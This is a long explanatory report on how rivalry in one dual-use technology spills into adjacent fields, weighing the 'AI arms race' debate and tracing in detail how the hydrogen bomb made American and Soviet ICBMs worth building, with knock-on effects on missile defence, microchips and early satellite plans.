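# How competition in one dual-use technology spreads to adjacent fields

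## What it means for a race to spread, and how to tell

When two states compete over one technology, the competition sometimes spreads to an adjacent one. The hydrogen bomb, for instance, made it worth building the intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that carries a warhead between continents. The governments that compete hardest over AI also compete in cyber operations and biotechnology, but it is not obvious whether the AI competition drives the other two or all three come from the same underlying rivalry.

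Most of the technologies involved are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. For example, a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs.

In a race, rivals speed up or enlarge an effort because of what each believes the other is doing. The effort need not involve weapons. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author reasoned that a line to Seistan would give Britain a defensive advantage if only Britain built one, and Russia an offensive advantage if only Russia did. If both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money without improving its position, but that was still better than letting Russia build alone. He therefore favoured building the railway. He never mentioned that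 both sides might refrain from building, and Jervis remarks that this omission strongly biased the analysis.

An arms race is a race in weapons, such as the one in warships between Britain and Germany before the First World War. A wider race for scientific or commercial lead is not itself an arms race, though it can include one. An adjacent field is one that the first technology could plausibly affect, because the two work together, are alternatives for the same job, draw on the same people and tools, or look alike from outside. Missiles, for example, are adjacent to warheads. Spillover occurs when a race in one technology causes a race in another that would otherwise have come later, been smaller or not happened. If two states begin building missile defences only because each has seen the other's missiles, the missile race has spilled over.

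Jervis's article explains why states race even when neither wants a war. He attributes it to the security dilemma, in which many of the steps that make one state safer make others less safe. A householder can bar the windows without threatening the neighbors, but Britain could not protect its shipping without threatening other states, because a navy able to keep the sea lanes open could also raid coasts and cut off colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet of its own, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, argued that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls the British position half correct. The German navy was an anti-British instrument, but German colonies and trade were also vulnerable to the British navy. The dilemma is most severe when being caught unprepared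 would be ruinous, because a state that could not survive a surprise will act on the first ambiguous sign instead of waiting to see what its rival does.

### The argument over the "AI arms race"

AI fits these definitions awkwardly. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, points out that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity or the internal combustion engine than a tank or a missile. He accepts that nations may well be in a technology race to adopt it, but denies that they are in an arms race. He uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which requires military spending to grow abnormally fast in two or more states at once because of their rivalry rather than domestic politics. Wallace put the historical average at 4 to 5 per cent growth a year, after inflation. In an arms race, growth is above 10 per cent and can reach 20 or 25. For comparison, Scharre cites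 an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7 per cent of its budget.

The American figures have since risen sharply. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* puts the defence budget for 2026 at $1 trillion, more than 13 per cent above the year before. The Star's *The AI race* (2026) reports a presidential proposal of $1.5 trillion for 2027, around 50 per cent more again. That request includes $53.6 billion for drones and autonomous warfare, according to Ars Technica's *Pentagon wants $54B for drones, more than most nations’ military budgets* (2026). In The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*, Senator Joni Ernst describes one Pentagon group for autonomous systems as going from $225 million to $55 billion in a single year.

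This is a budget request, not an appropriation, and much of the money would buy airframes, training and logistics rather than AI. Wallace's test also requires a second state to be doing the same thing for the same reason. Still, small American budgets alone are no longer grounds for dismissing the idea of an arms race. Scharre has kept to his view. He told Luisa Rodriguez in a later interview that AI takes roughly 1 per cent of the Pentagon's budget and that "adoption competition" describes the contest better.

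His argument from the nature of the technology has held up better than his argument from spending. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that scholars tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole because AI is general-purpose. They also agree that a technology race in AI could include an arms race in its military applications. It makes sense to call AI competition in general a technology race, with arms races inside it over military applications such as autonomous drones.

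Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, defends the looser phrase as a metaphor for competition driven by fear of falling behind. Critics of the metaphor object that AI research is carried out across borders by firms and scientists, not by governments. Kot replies that governments decide how transnational the research remains, as the United States did in October 2022 when it restricted exports of advanced chips to China. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* describes a separate, remaining difficulty. The leading companies work for profit and do not build weapons, and there are so many possible measures of who is ahead that a writer can support any story by choosing among them.

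Some writers doubt that there is a race, at least towards the most powerful systems. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it far from clear that China and the United States are racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, because China does not obviously talk or act that way in public and the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports. But they add that China may feel compelled to race if the story of a race takes hold. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, make the same point more sharply. They argue that AI competition has no finish line and that knowledge leaks so fast that a leader's progress often helps its rivals advance. Yet each side's investment looks hostile to the other, so talk of a race can create the security dilemma it describes.

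*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents how American politicians also use talk of a race with China as a central argument against regulating AI at home. One government's announcement that it is racing is therefore poor evidence about the other government. The race can still be real, since a race by definition depends on what rivals believe.

### Five channels

A race could start another in at least five ways.

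A race spreads most directly through complements. A complement is a technology that becomes more valuable when its owner also has the first one, as the long-range missile did for owners of the hydrogen bomb. The owner of the first technology then has a better reason to want the second, even if nothing about the rival has changed.

Shared means lower the cost of a second programme rather than raising its value. The second programme gets people, laboratories, tools or knowledge from the first, so it has less to build itself. The CIA judged in 1957 that a country with fairly large civilian reactors and processing facilities needed only a relatively small further investment to begin a weapons programme.

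Suspicion is when one side starts a programme because it believes, rightly or wrongly, that a rival has one. Scharre notes that fear of French work on poison gas helped spur Germany's interest in chemical weapons in the First World War. Suspicion counts as spillover only if the first race caused it, for example when secrecy around one programme led the other side to imagine a second. Two governments that distrust each other about everything would suspect each other in the new field even without the first race.

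A race can spread as a borrowed template, when people copy its institutions, budgets and arguments to start another. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China proposed "a Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most cognitive tasks as well as the most competent humans. The White House plan for AI, which Arbel and Tokson quote, promises to win "just like we won the space race". This copying can happen decades after the first race has ended. It can also spread restraint, and Hatz records other proposals for AI that are modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency or the European physics laboratory CERN.

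Displacement happens when a limit on the technology in the first race shifts effort to an unrestricted one. If a treaty caps battleships, the shipyards, designers and naval budget remain, and an admiral will look for a type of ship that the treaty leaves out.

### Technologies that outsiders cannot read

How much suspicion a programme arouses depends partly on the technology. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe sort military technologies along two dimensions, one of which is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. This depends on physical traits such as size, whether the two uses share a path of development, how states deploy the equipment, and how quickly an owner could convert it. A battleship is easy to distinguish because it has heavy guns and armour that no cargo ship carries, while some lethal microbes are hard to distinguish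 because they also have peaceful uses and are invisible to the naked eye.

Integration is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the civilian economy. Nuclear technology has a few important uses in each, all separate from other activities, whereas aircraft have many.

Vaynman and Volpe built the theory to explain arms control. If a technology is hard to distinguish, a treaty needs inspectors. If it is also deeply integrated, inspectors will see much that has nothing to do with the treaty, so states will refuse to let them in. States accepted intrusive inspection of nuclear plants, which are hard to assess from outside but isolated. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 managed without inspectors because warships are easy to recognise. Technologies that are both hard to distinguish and deeply integrated fall into what Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone" for agreements.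 Of the 24 technologies they examined, they place cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970 in this zone. The main agreement on any of these, the Biological Weapons Convention, has serious verification problems. They expect AI to fall in the dead zone too.

Kot extends the explanation for failed treaties to new races. A state that cannot tell whether its rival's laboratories serve medicine or war cannot rely on peaceful explanations, so it competes as a precaution. Kot adds that the difficulty depends on more than the technology. Foreigners find every programme harder to interpret where private firms answer to the state and where civilian and military industry are closely connected. From the 1990s the United States approved dual-use exports to China for civilian users and refused those that would directly help the Chinese military. As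 Chinese companies and the Chinese army became harder to separate, Washington gave up that distinction for the most advanced technologies and restricted their export to the whole country. Kot concedes that a single case cannot establish a general theory.

The case is still suggestive, but it can be read in two ways. Doubt about a rival's AI companies can easily extend to its biotechnology companies, which looks like suspicion spreading from one field to the next. But if the doubt is about the country's whole political economy, it existed before either race began.

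The theory also implies that effort displaced by a treaty will tend to move into fields that are hard to observe, because states succeed in limiting the activities they can see and inspect. This inference goes beyond what Vaynman and Volpe claim.

### One rivalry, two races

The alternative explanation to all five channels is a common cause, in which one rivalry drives both races and neither race causes the other. Two governments that fear each other will spend more on ships, code-breaking and laboratories in the same years because of that fear.

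A race in one technology can also reduce competition in an adjacent one. This can happen when the second technology is a substitute, meaning that it is less valuable to a state that also has the first. For example, a state with nuclear weapons may see little further use for poison gas as a deterrent. Statistics on weapons programmes can help to check this.

An example invented for this report, with numbers that measure nothing real, shows why these explanations are hard to separate. A state already has technology A and is deciding whether to start technology B. It starts B when

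v + k + s + h ≥ c

Here v is what B is worth by itself, k is what owning A adds to that, s is suspicion that the rival has B, h is general hostility towards the rival, and c is B's cost, which is set to 5.

| Situation | v | k | s | h | Sum | Does the state start B? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B on its own merits | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | No |
| Complement | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 | Yes |
| Suspicion | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 5 | Yes |
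| Common cause | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 | Yes |
| Substitute | 6 | −4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | No |

The suspicion row holds even if the rival has no programme. Once the state has started B, the rival has a real programme to worry about, and its own s rises.

Shared means and borrowed templates lower the cost of B, the other side of the inequality. If A's engineers and laboratories cut that cost from 5 to 2, the state starts B on its own merits. Displacement can change either side, since a limit on A may free money for B or leave a gap that makes B worth more.

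A and B rise together in three of the five rows, so someone who watches only the two programmes cannot tell which term caused the rise. But the right policy depends on the row. Abolishing A would stop B in the complement row and leave B unchanged in the common-cause row. In the substitute row it would start B, because the sum would go back up to 6.

Real cases are likely to mix spillover and common cause. If k is 4, h is 3 and v is still 2, the sum is 9. Removing either k or h leaves enough to start B, so A added to the case for B but wasn't necessary. If k is 2 and h is 1, the sum is exactly 5, and B needs both. Whether B came from spillover or a common cause then has no clear answer, and it is more useful to ask how much later or smaller the second race would have been without the first.

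### Four tests

Four tests help to separate the explanations, and every case that follows has to face them.

Timing is the easiest test to apply. If A caused B, B should speed up after A did, preferably soon after an identifiable event in A. The test is better at ruling out spillover than at establishing it, because a single rivalry driving both A and B will produce the same order of events whenever A is quicker to build. An outside shock can also speed up both. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, judge that wars involving smaller powers are likely to accelerate military competition in AI, because they demonstrate on the battlefield what the technology can do. If two programmes accelerate after such a war, the war may explain more of the change than any influence between the programmes.

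Documents that decision-makers wrote at the time are better evidence. The railway memorandum of 1903 is good evidence of a race because its reasoning depends on what Russia might do. A document that justified missiles by the weight of a new warhead would be equally good evidence of a complement. Memoirs and public speeches are weaker evidence. Officials who want money have a strong reason to invoke the enemy. Rendall and colleagues observe that much of the lobbying behind the AI race story comes from the technology industry, and they compare it with earlier episodes in which groups with inside information and a stake in competitive policies exaggerated foreign threats.

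It also matters whether the effort would have happened anyway. With dual-use technologies, some of it often would have, because companies and hospitals would have paid for a good part of the work. Wallace's definition addresses the same concern by excluding spending that grows for domestic reasons. Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, but it helps to compare states that had A and never wanted B, or that built B without ever owning A.

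The last test is whether the rival reacted in the second field, since one state's new programme is not yet a race. If Britain had built its line to Seistan and Russia had ignored it, there would have been no railway race. A case can therefore show spillover of effort, where A plainly led one state into B, without showing that the race spread.

Timing and the rival's reaction are usually the easiest facts to find, but both are about as consistent with a common cause as with spillover. Telling the two apart therefore depends mostly on the documents and the comparisons.

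## Nuclear weapons and long-range rockets

The V-2, which the German army began firing at Allied cities in 1944, was the first effective long-range ballistic missile. A ballistic missile burns its fuel at the start of the flight, then coasts like an artillery shell, rising above the dense lower atmosphere before falling to its target. The V-2 carried about a tonne of explosive some 320 kilometres, and nobody could stop one in flight.

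The V-2 was a poor weapon. Rockets aimed at London often landed miles off target, so they were useless against anything smaller than a city. Each one also used up an engine and a guidance system to deliver one tonne of explosive, whereas a bomber could return and fly again. Germany fired roughly 3,000 V-2s, which delivered a total of about 3,000 tonnes of explosive, an amount Allied bombers in 1945 could drop in a night or two.

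A warhead that could destroy a whole city would make a long-range rocket worth its price. *The United States Air Force and the Emergence of the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile* (Gainor, 2011) reports that within hours of the bombing of Hiroshima, some American officers were anticipating nuclear-armed missiles. Yet the US Air Force did not begin a serious effort to build an ICBM until March 1954, and historians disagree about why it waited. If the hydrogen bomb ended the delay, competition in warheads spread to rockets, but the bomb matters much less if the cause was new officials or worsening relations with Moscow.

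### Nine slow years

Early nuclear bombs were poorly suited to long-range rockets. They weighed five tons and were effective within a radius of about half a mile, according to a history of the ICBM in Air & Space Forces Magazine. A missile would have to carry that weight across an ocean and land very close to the target.

In January 1951 the Air Force paid Convair, an aircraft manufacturer, to study a long-range missile, which became the Atlas. According to Neufeld's *Ballistic Missiles in the United States Air Force* (1990), the missile had to carry an 8,000-pound atomic warhead 5,000 nautical miles with a circular error probable of 1,500 feet, meaning that half the missiles should land within 1,500 feet of the target. That distance is about one part in 20,000 of the range. General Bernard Schriever, who later ran the missile programme, told Congress that a missile designed in 1951 would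 have weighed a million pounds and needed seven engines.

Nobody knew how to protect the warhead either, which would re-enter the atmosphere so fast that the heat would destroy it. In 1950 Major General John Sessums urged a panel of the Air Force's scientific advisers to support a stronger missile programme. He later told Schwiebert (*USAF's Ballistic Missiles*, 1964) that they had laughed him out of the room and asked whether he was trying to sell them a meteorite.

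After the war the Air Force lost most of its people and much of its budget. In June 1947 it ranked long-range missiles fourth among its missile priorities, behind weapons for air defence and weapons to support its bombers and fighters. It cancelled Convair's first long-range rocket project, which had only three test launches. Quarrels between the services also slowed the work, according to *U.S. Strategic Missile and Armament Systems (1950s–60s)*, a history of the Minuteman missile.

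The older explanation for the delay is that Air Force officers neglected missiles because they were attached to piloted bombers. The historians Robert Perry, in the 1960s, and Edmund Beard, in *Developing the ICBM* (1976), both argued this, and Beard thought the United States could have had an ICBM considerably earlier.

Good evidence supports Beard's view. In 1951 and 1952 the Air Force's own research command asked for faster work on Atlas, but the Air Staff in Washington resisted. Over four years the Pentagon spent more than $450 million on the Snark and the Navaho, two winged missiles that flew much like pilotless aircraft, and only $26.2 million on the ICBM, according to another article in Air & Space Forces Magazine. Around 1953 the head of the research command, Lieutenant General Earle Partridge, objected to an official Air Force letter that treated missiles as just another weapon.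 He warned that "old fogies" would insist on sticking with aircraft. Beard also considered the weight of the bomb a false issue, because lighter atomic bombs seemed feasible from 1948.

Gainor went back to the records of the Air Force, the Pentagon's missile committees and the Truman administration, and came to a different conclusion. He concedes that the Air Staff moved slowly in 1951 and 1952, partly because it expected Atlas to take another decade. But people with no attachment to bombers had the same priorities. President Truman appointed an industrialist, K. T. Keller, to speed up missile work in 1950, and Keller concentrated on anti-aircraft missiles because Soviet bombers were the immediate danger. Gainor also finds that Beard relied on Truman's memoirs for his claims about light bombs and hardly considered how much more powerful the hydrogen bomb was.

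Schwiebert adds that the Air Force was following scientific advice. Its chief adviser, Theodore von Kármán, reported in 1945 that ballistic missiles were far off and that the way to reach them was to develop winged missiles first. As the Air Force's own historian, Schwiebert had some reason to defend it, but Sessums's story supports his account.

The Soviet Union offers a better test of whether attachment to bombers delayed the ICBM, because the army's artillery directorate ran ballistic missiles there. Beard believed that the Soviet ICBM programme had begun in 1946, which would make the American delay look like negligence. Records that became available after the Cold War show that Soviet leaders approved their first ICBM in May 1954, two months after the Americans. Stalin had also favoured bombs and bombers, and between 1947 and 1949 he gave nuclear weapons nearly seven times as much money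 as missiles. Attachment to aircraft may have delayed Atlas by a year or two, but it cannot explain why two such different organisations started at almost the same time.

### From the hydrogen bomb to Atlas

On 1 November 1952 the United States exploded its first thermonuclear device, code-named Mike, on a Pacific atoll. An ordinary atomic bomb splits heavy atoms. A thermonuclear bomb, or hydrogen bomb, uses an atomic explosion to fuse hydrogen into helium, which releases far more energy. Mike yielded 10.4 megatons (million tons of TNT), more than 800 times as much as the Hiroshima bomb. It weighed 82 tons because its liquid fuel needed refrigeration, which made it useless as a weapon. Designers were already working on lighter bombs with solid fuel.

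Eight weeks later a committee under the aeronautics professor Clark Millikan advised the Air Force to relax the specification for Atlas, citing "anticipated developments in atomic warheads". The committee still expected no prototype before 1962.

A forecast made in March 1953 changed minds. The physicist Edward Teller and the mathematician John von Neumann told the Air Force's scientific advisers that by 1960 a bomb weighing less than a ton could explode with the force of a megaton, 50 times the power of the warhead originally planned for Atlas. Schriever, then a colonel, was there to talk about a bomber. In May he went to Princeton to check the forecast with von Neumann. Trevor Gardner, the new assistant for research to the Secretary of the Air Force, made the same trip twelve days later.

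In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested its own thermonuclear bomb, which was fairly weak. Many American military experts believed that the Soviets could also deliver it by ICBM, according to the National Park Service's *The American ICBM Program*, although no Soviet ICBM programme existed yet.

That October Gardner set up a committee of eleven scientists and engineers, code-named Teapot and chaired by von Neumann, to review the long-range missiles. He chose members who he hoped could win over sceptics in the Air Force. Meanwhile Bruno Augenstein, a physicist at RAND, which did research for the Air Force, was finishing a study of the same question. RAND and the committee reported within two days of each other in February 1954, and both favoured Atlas. The National Park Service describes the reports as independent, but they were not fully so, because Augenstein had briefed the committee the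 previous December and von Neumann had led the panel that confirmed the forecast of a light bomb.

| Date | Source of the specification | Warhead (pounds) | Accuracy | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1951 | Air Force contract | 8,000 | 1,500 feet | – |
| December 1952 | Millikan's committee | 3,000 | 1 mile | 1962 at the earliest |
| February 1954 | RAND | 1,500 | 3,000 feet | Before 1960 |
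| February 1954 | Teapot committee | 1,500 | 2 to 3 nautical miles | In 6 to 8 years |

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a solid-fuelled hydrogen bomb, which exploded with nearly three times the expected force. On 19 March the Secretary of the Air Force ordered the Air Force to go ahead with Gardner's plan for Atlas, at $1.5 billion over five years. Its generals had agreed partly because they feared losing the ICBM to the army if they resisted. In May the Air Force gave Atlas its highest development priority.

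The missile became smaller as its warhead became lighter. Augenstein estimated that reducing the warhead from 3,000 pounds to 1,500 would allow a missile 40 per cent smaller. The Atlas that eventually flew had three engines and weighed about 250,000 pounds, a quarter of the 1951 estimate.

Research unrelated to the bomb helped remove one of the obstacles, the heat of re-entry. In the summer of 1952 H. Julian Allen, an engineer at a government aeronautics laboratory in California, worked out that a blunt warhead would survive re-entry better than a pointed one, because a blunt body pushes a shock wave ahead of it that carries much of the heat away. Augenstein used this result in his study. Hugh Dryden, who headed the agency that employed Allen, later gave it equal credit with the light hydrogen bomb for making the ICBM possible. Gainor thinks historians have undervalued it, although he finds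 much less evidence tying it to the 1954 decision.

### How far could a missile miss?

The accuracy requirement fell only partly because the bomb was so much stronger, as simple arithmetic shows. Officials and historians usually cite the stronger bomb as the reason.

The blast from an explosion spreads through a volume, and volume grows with the cube of the radius. The distance at which a bomb does a given amount of damage therefore grows roughly with the cube root of its yield. For a bomb 50 times as strong:

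50^(1/3) ≈ 3.7

If 1,500 feet was the right accuracy requirement for the old warhead, the right one for the new warhead was 3.7 times that, or about 5,500 feet. This is 0.9 of a nautical mile, close to what Millikan's committee had suggested. The Teapot committee accepted an error of 2 to 3 nautical miles, which is 8 to 12 times the old figure. For blast alone to justify that, the new warhead would have had to be 530 to 1,800 times as strong as the old one. The old warhead's yield was 20 kilotons, so the new one would have needed about 10 to 36 megatons. Mike's yield was only around the bottom of that range.

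The gap is easier to see as a chance of success. Suppose that a 20-kiloton bomb destroys its target within half a mile, or 2,640 feet, and that missiles scatter around the aiming point in the usual bell-shaped pattern. The chance that one lands within a distance R of the target is then

1 − (1/2)^((R/CEP)²)

where CEP is the circular error probable.

| | 1951 requirement | Teapot, 2 nautical miles | Teapot, 3 nautical miles |
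|---|---|---|---|
| Yield (kilotons) | 20 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Destructive radius (feet) | 2,640 | 9,700 | 9,700 |
| CEP (feet) | 1,500 | 12,200 | 18,200 |
| Chance of landing close enough | 88% | 36% | 18% |

These numbers are rough, since the destructive radius depends on what the target is made of. Heat also reaches further than blast as bombs get bigger, and fallout drifts further still. But the committee had accepted a lower standard, and the missile of 1954 would have been far less likely than the missile of 1951 to succeed against a single factory or airfield.

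One reason is that the target was now a whole city, which a bomb can hit even if it lands two miles from the centre. Time's *Missiles Away*, a magazine account of the programme, explained that an ICBM no longer had to hit a "pickle barrel" a mile wide, because a megaton warhead would destroy a large city.

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie concluded in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990) that the old accuracy requirement had also been too strict, and he suspected that the Air Force's preference for bombers had helped to shape it. Guidance did not improve much in the early 1950s, so the easiest way to make the missile practical was to relax the requirement. Gardner wanted eminent scientists to confirm that an ICBM was feasible, which was easier with a requirement that engineers could meet.

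The older view of the Air Force is partly right. The stronger bomb accounts for a factor of 3.7, and the Air Force could have loosened its requirement by the remaining factor of 2 to 3 at any time. But it would have gained little. With the old bomb, it would still have had a million-pound rocket that destroyed a circle a mile across and often missed its target.

### The R-7

The Soviet rocket was large because of a mistaken estimate. In the autumn of 1953 Soviet leaders wanted to put a thermonuclear warhead on the ICBM that their chief rocket designer, Sergei Korolev, was proposing. They asked the physicist Andrei Sakharov how much future bombs would weigh. He answered five or six tons, based on a design that later failed. Korolev had planned for three tons, so his engineers scrapped their plans and made the rocket bigger. The government approved the larger rocket, the R-7, on 20 May 1954.

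The Americans shrank Atlas to carry less than a ton. The Soviet R-7's lifting power suited it to launching satellites such as Sputnik, but it was the worse weapon because it was much harder and more expensive to launch than Atlas. Both missiles first flew in 1957, and Atlas gave the United States an early lead in ICBMs ready for use.

The comparison separates the bomb's power from its light weight, which American accounts tend to treat together. Schriever credited the "thermonuclear breakthrough", by which he meant a bomb that was both powerful and light. The Soviets went ahead without knowing that a light bomb was possible. For them, the bomb's power was enough to justify even a huge rocket.

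The Soviet Union also had more use for an ICBM. Its Tu-4, a copy of the American B-29 bomber, could reach only the western United States, and only on a one-way flight. The jet bomber that followed could not make the round trip either. In the previous section's inequality, v, the missile's value on its own merits, was therefore higher for the Soviet Union. But v had been high since 1945, and the programme started only when the hydrogen bomb raised k, the bomb's own contribution.

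### The bomb or the rivalry?

The timing suggests that the hydrogen bomb drove the decision to build ICBMs, since the American and Soviet governments both approved one within nineteen months of the Mike test. General hostility is a weaker explanation, because the Cold War was already under way in 1947, when the Air Force ranked long-range missiles fourth. Hostility did rise in 1950, however, when the Korean War began, and Neufeld records that extra money from that war helped to pay for several missile projects at the time of Convair's 1951 study. RAND had also reported in December 1950, almost two years before Mike, that better engines and guidance made long-range missiles feasible. The rivalry therefore led to early ICBM studies, but the missile became a high priority because of the hydrogen bomb, Allen's blunt warhead and perhaps a new administration that favored missiles.

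The documents support both explanations. Schriever and another general, Donald Putt, told the Senate in 1956 that early warheads had held back the ICBM's development. They were speaking in hindsight and had a programme to defend, but they testified before Sputnik gave people a reason to revise their accounts. The Teapot committee's report dates from before the decision. Its technical case rests on the new warheads, but its main stated reason for hurrying was the danger that the Soviets were ahead.

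The committee knew very little about Soviet missiles. Von Neumann's colleagues toned down his draft's language about them because the intelligence was so thin. They agreed to say only that they could not rule out a Soviet lead, and he added a personal note of "grave concern". Some of the Air Force's intelligence was wrong. In 1951 and 1952 it received reports of a Soviet rocket engine twice as powerful as any American one, but Soviet designers were actually having more trouble with large engines than the Americans were. As late as March 1957 the CIA had no direct evidence of a Soviet ICBM programme.

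So competition spread from nuclear weapons to rockets partly because the two complement each other and partly because of suspicion. Some of that suspicion came from the nuclear race itself. Gainor suggests that the secrecy around the first Soviet atomic bomb, exploded in 1949, encouraged people to fear that missiles might appear in the same way. The rest was ordinary Cold War distrust, which would have existed without the bomb.

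Shared resources and borrowed methods of organisation played smaller parts. Both countries learned from captured V-2s and German engineers, which lowered the cost of an ICBM but did not prompt either country to start building one. Gardner and Schriever ordered a second version of each important system in case the first failed, much as the wartime Manhattan Project had pursued uranium and plutonium bombs together. In 1946 Stalin set up a high-level missile committee similar to the one that ran his nuclear programme, but it was gone by 1949. Organisation alone did not produce a race while the available warheads did not justify building long-range rockets to carry them.

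Gainor believes that Atlas could have begun without the Eisenhower administration but not, in the mid-1950s, without the hydrogen bomb. This does not rule out a later start. Under the plan in force before 1954, the Air Force expected a working missile about five years later than Augenstein thought possible with the new warheads, more money and a higher priority. If the estimates of the time were right, the Air Force would have had an ICBM in the mid-1960s even without the hydrogen bomb, though perhaps four times as heavy and presumably in smaller numbers. Money and priority account for some of the five-year difference, but the Air Force granted both largely because of the bomb.

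It is harder to say how much each government was reacting to the other. They approved their missiles two months apart, and the Americans, at least, knew almost nothing about the other programme. The programmes therefore began as parallel decisions to exploit the same invention, though the Americans hurried because they imagined that the Soviets were building a missile too. The missile race became open in 1957, when the Soviet Union announced a successful test of the R-7. After Sputnik, American intelligence exaggerated the number of Soviet missiles, and Washington spent more on its own.

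The changes to Atlas and the R-7 are still unusually strong evidence that nuclear weapons made long-range missiles worth building. American and Soviet engineers sized their rockets to carry the warheads that physicists had promised them. A general rise in fear would have increased funding for missiles, but it would not have made Atlas smaller and the R-7 larger in the same few months.

### Defences and microchips

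The ICBM in turn created a demand for protection against it. RAND's *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* judged that the defences planned for American bomber bases in the 1950s would be useless against a missile that arrived with almost no warning. It proposed shelters for the bombers and for missiles on the ground. Shelters were a good defence because the first ICBMs were inaccurate and could carry little, and a warhead that missed by two miles could wreck a city but leave a concrete shelter standing.

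Shooting the missiles down was more ambitious. The US Army had begun developing an anti-aircraft missile, the Nike, in 1944, and Keller had rushed it into production. The Army built later versions to intercept ICBMs, the Nike-Zeus in the 1960s and the Spartan in the 1970s. A 1972 treaty with the Soviet Union restricted such defences on both sides, and the United States later shut down the Spartan's system because of its cost and doubts that it worked.

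Most of this was clearly spillover, and it also passes the test of the rival's reaction. By the mid-1960s the United States was speeding up work on a new submarine missile, the Poseidon, partly as a hedge against a full-scale Soviet anti-missile defence. Competition in missiles had led to competition in defences, which in turn drove more work on missiles. But some of the defence effort was older than the ICBM, since the Nike began as a defence against aircraft, and some of it outlasted the rivalry. The United States spent an estimated $60 billion on missile defence between 1983 and 1999, although the Soviet Union ceased to exist in 1991. By then the programme also had domestic supporters whose support did not depend on any Soviet reaction.

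Long-range rockets also affected electronics. Minuteman, the solid-fuelled ICBM that followed Atlas, carried a computer to guide it. In the early 1960s the Air Force wanted more computing power without more weight, so it had this computer redesigned around integrated circuits, which put many components on one small piece of silicon. The chips were still too expensive for most civilian buyers. The Minuteman programme and the Apollo moon programme became two of the first large customers for them, and these orders helped manufacturers learn to make chips cheaply and reliably.

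The missile race clearly pushed effort into microelectronics, but it may not have started a race there. The Air Force bought chips because it had a missile to guide, and it would have wanted them whatever Soviet electronics engineers were doing. The firms competed with one another for the contracts. The Soviet Union built its own centre for microelectronics in the 1960s, at Zelenograd near Moscow, but it also wanted chips for radars and computers, which was reason enough to build one without Minuteman. Unless Soviet planners acted because of the American orders, Minuteman sped up the chip industry without starting a race between the two countries.

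## Rockets, satellites and surveillance from space

An ICBM is travelling at about 7 kilometres a second when its engines stop, and a satellite in low orbit moves at about 7.8. A rocket that can carry a heavy warhead between continents can therefore put a lighter object into orbit, usually with a small extra stage on top. Most of the first space launchers were adapted missiles. Gainor's examples include the Atlas, the Titan and the intermediate-range Thor. The US Army's Redstone missile could fly only about 320 kilometres, but with upper stages it launched the first American satellite in 1958. The Soviet R-7 was too large to be a good weapon, but its descendants still carry spacecraft.

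The missile race also made surveillance from orbit more urgent, because a missile based in the Soviet Union could reach an American city in about half an hour and foreigners could not visit most of the country. Missiles also supplied the launchers for spy satellites. But the satellites were only partly a spillover from the missile race, since the idea is older than any ICBM and American officials wanted to photograph the Soviet Union before it had long-range missiles.

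### Plans before Sputnik

In May 1946 RAND, then a project within the Douglas Aircraft Company, sent the Army Air Forces its *Preliminary Design of an Experimental World-Circling Spaceship*. RAND's engineers thought they could put 500 pounds into orbit in five years for $150 million. They listed observation among the military uses, since a satellite would be very hard for an enemy to bring down, and noted that the work would also help in building a long-range missile. They expected the first satellite to impress the world about as much as the atomic bomb had.

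Nobody funded the satellite idea, but RAND kept studying it. In March 1954, the month the Air Force committed itself to Atlas, RAND proposed a satellite that would send television pictures of the ground by radio. The Air Force took up the proposal as project WS-117L but gave it little money.

In February 1955 a panel under James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported to President Eisenhower on the danger of surprise attack. It urged faster work on ballistic missiles and better intelligence about the Soviet Union. Edwin Land, the inventor of the Polaroid camera, led the panel's work on intelligence and had already helped persuade Eisenhower to build the U-2, a spy plane meant to fly above the reach of Soviet defences. The panel also suggested a small scientific satellite, partly to set a precedent. If no government objected to it passing overhead, governments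 would find it harder to object later to a satellite with a camera.

The National Security Council made this American policy in May 1955. In its paper, the Council insisted that the satellite must not delay the missile programmes and predicted that the first country to launch one would gain considerable prestige. Officials had already linked surveillance, missiles and prestige more than two years before the first satellite reached orbit.

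On 4 October 1957 an R-7 launched Sputnik, an 84-kilogram sphere with a radio transmitter. The launch alarmed Americans mainly because it confirmed that the Soviet Union had a rocket of intercontinental range. It also set the precedent that Washington wanted. Four days later Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defence, told Eisenhower that the Soviets might have done the United States a good turn by establishing that a satellite could cross other countries freely.

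### Film from orbit

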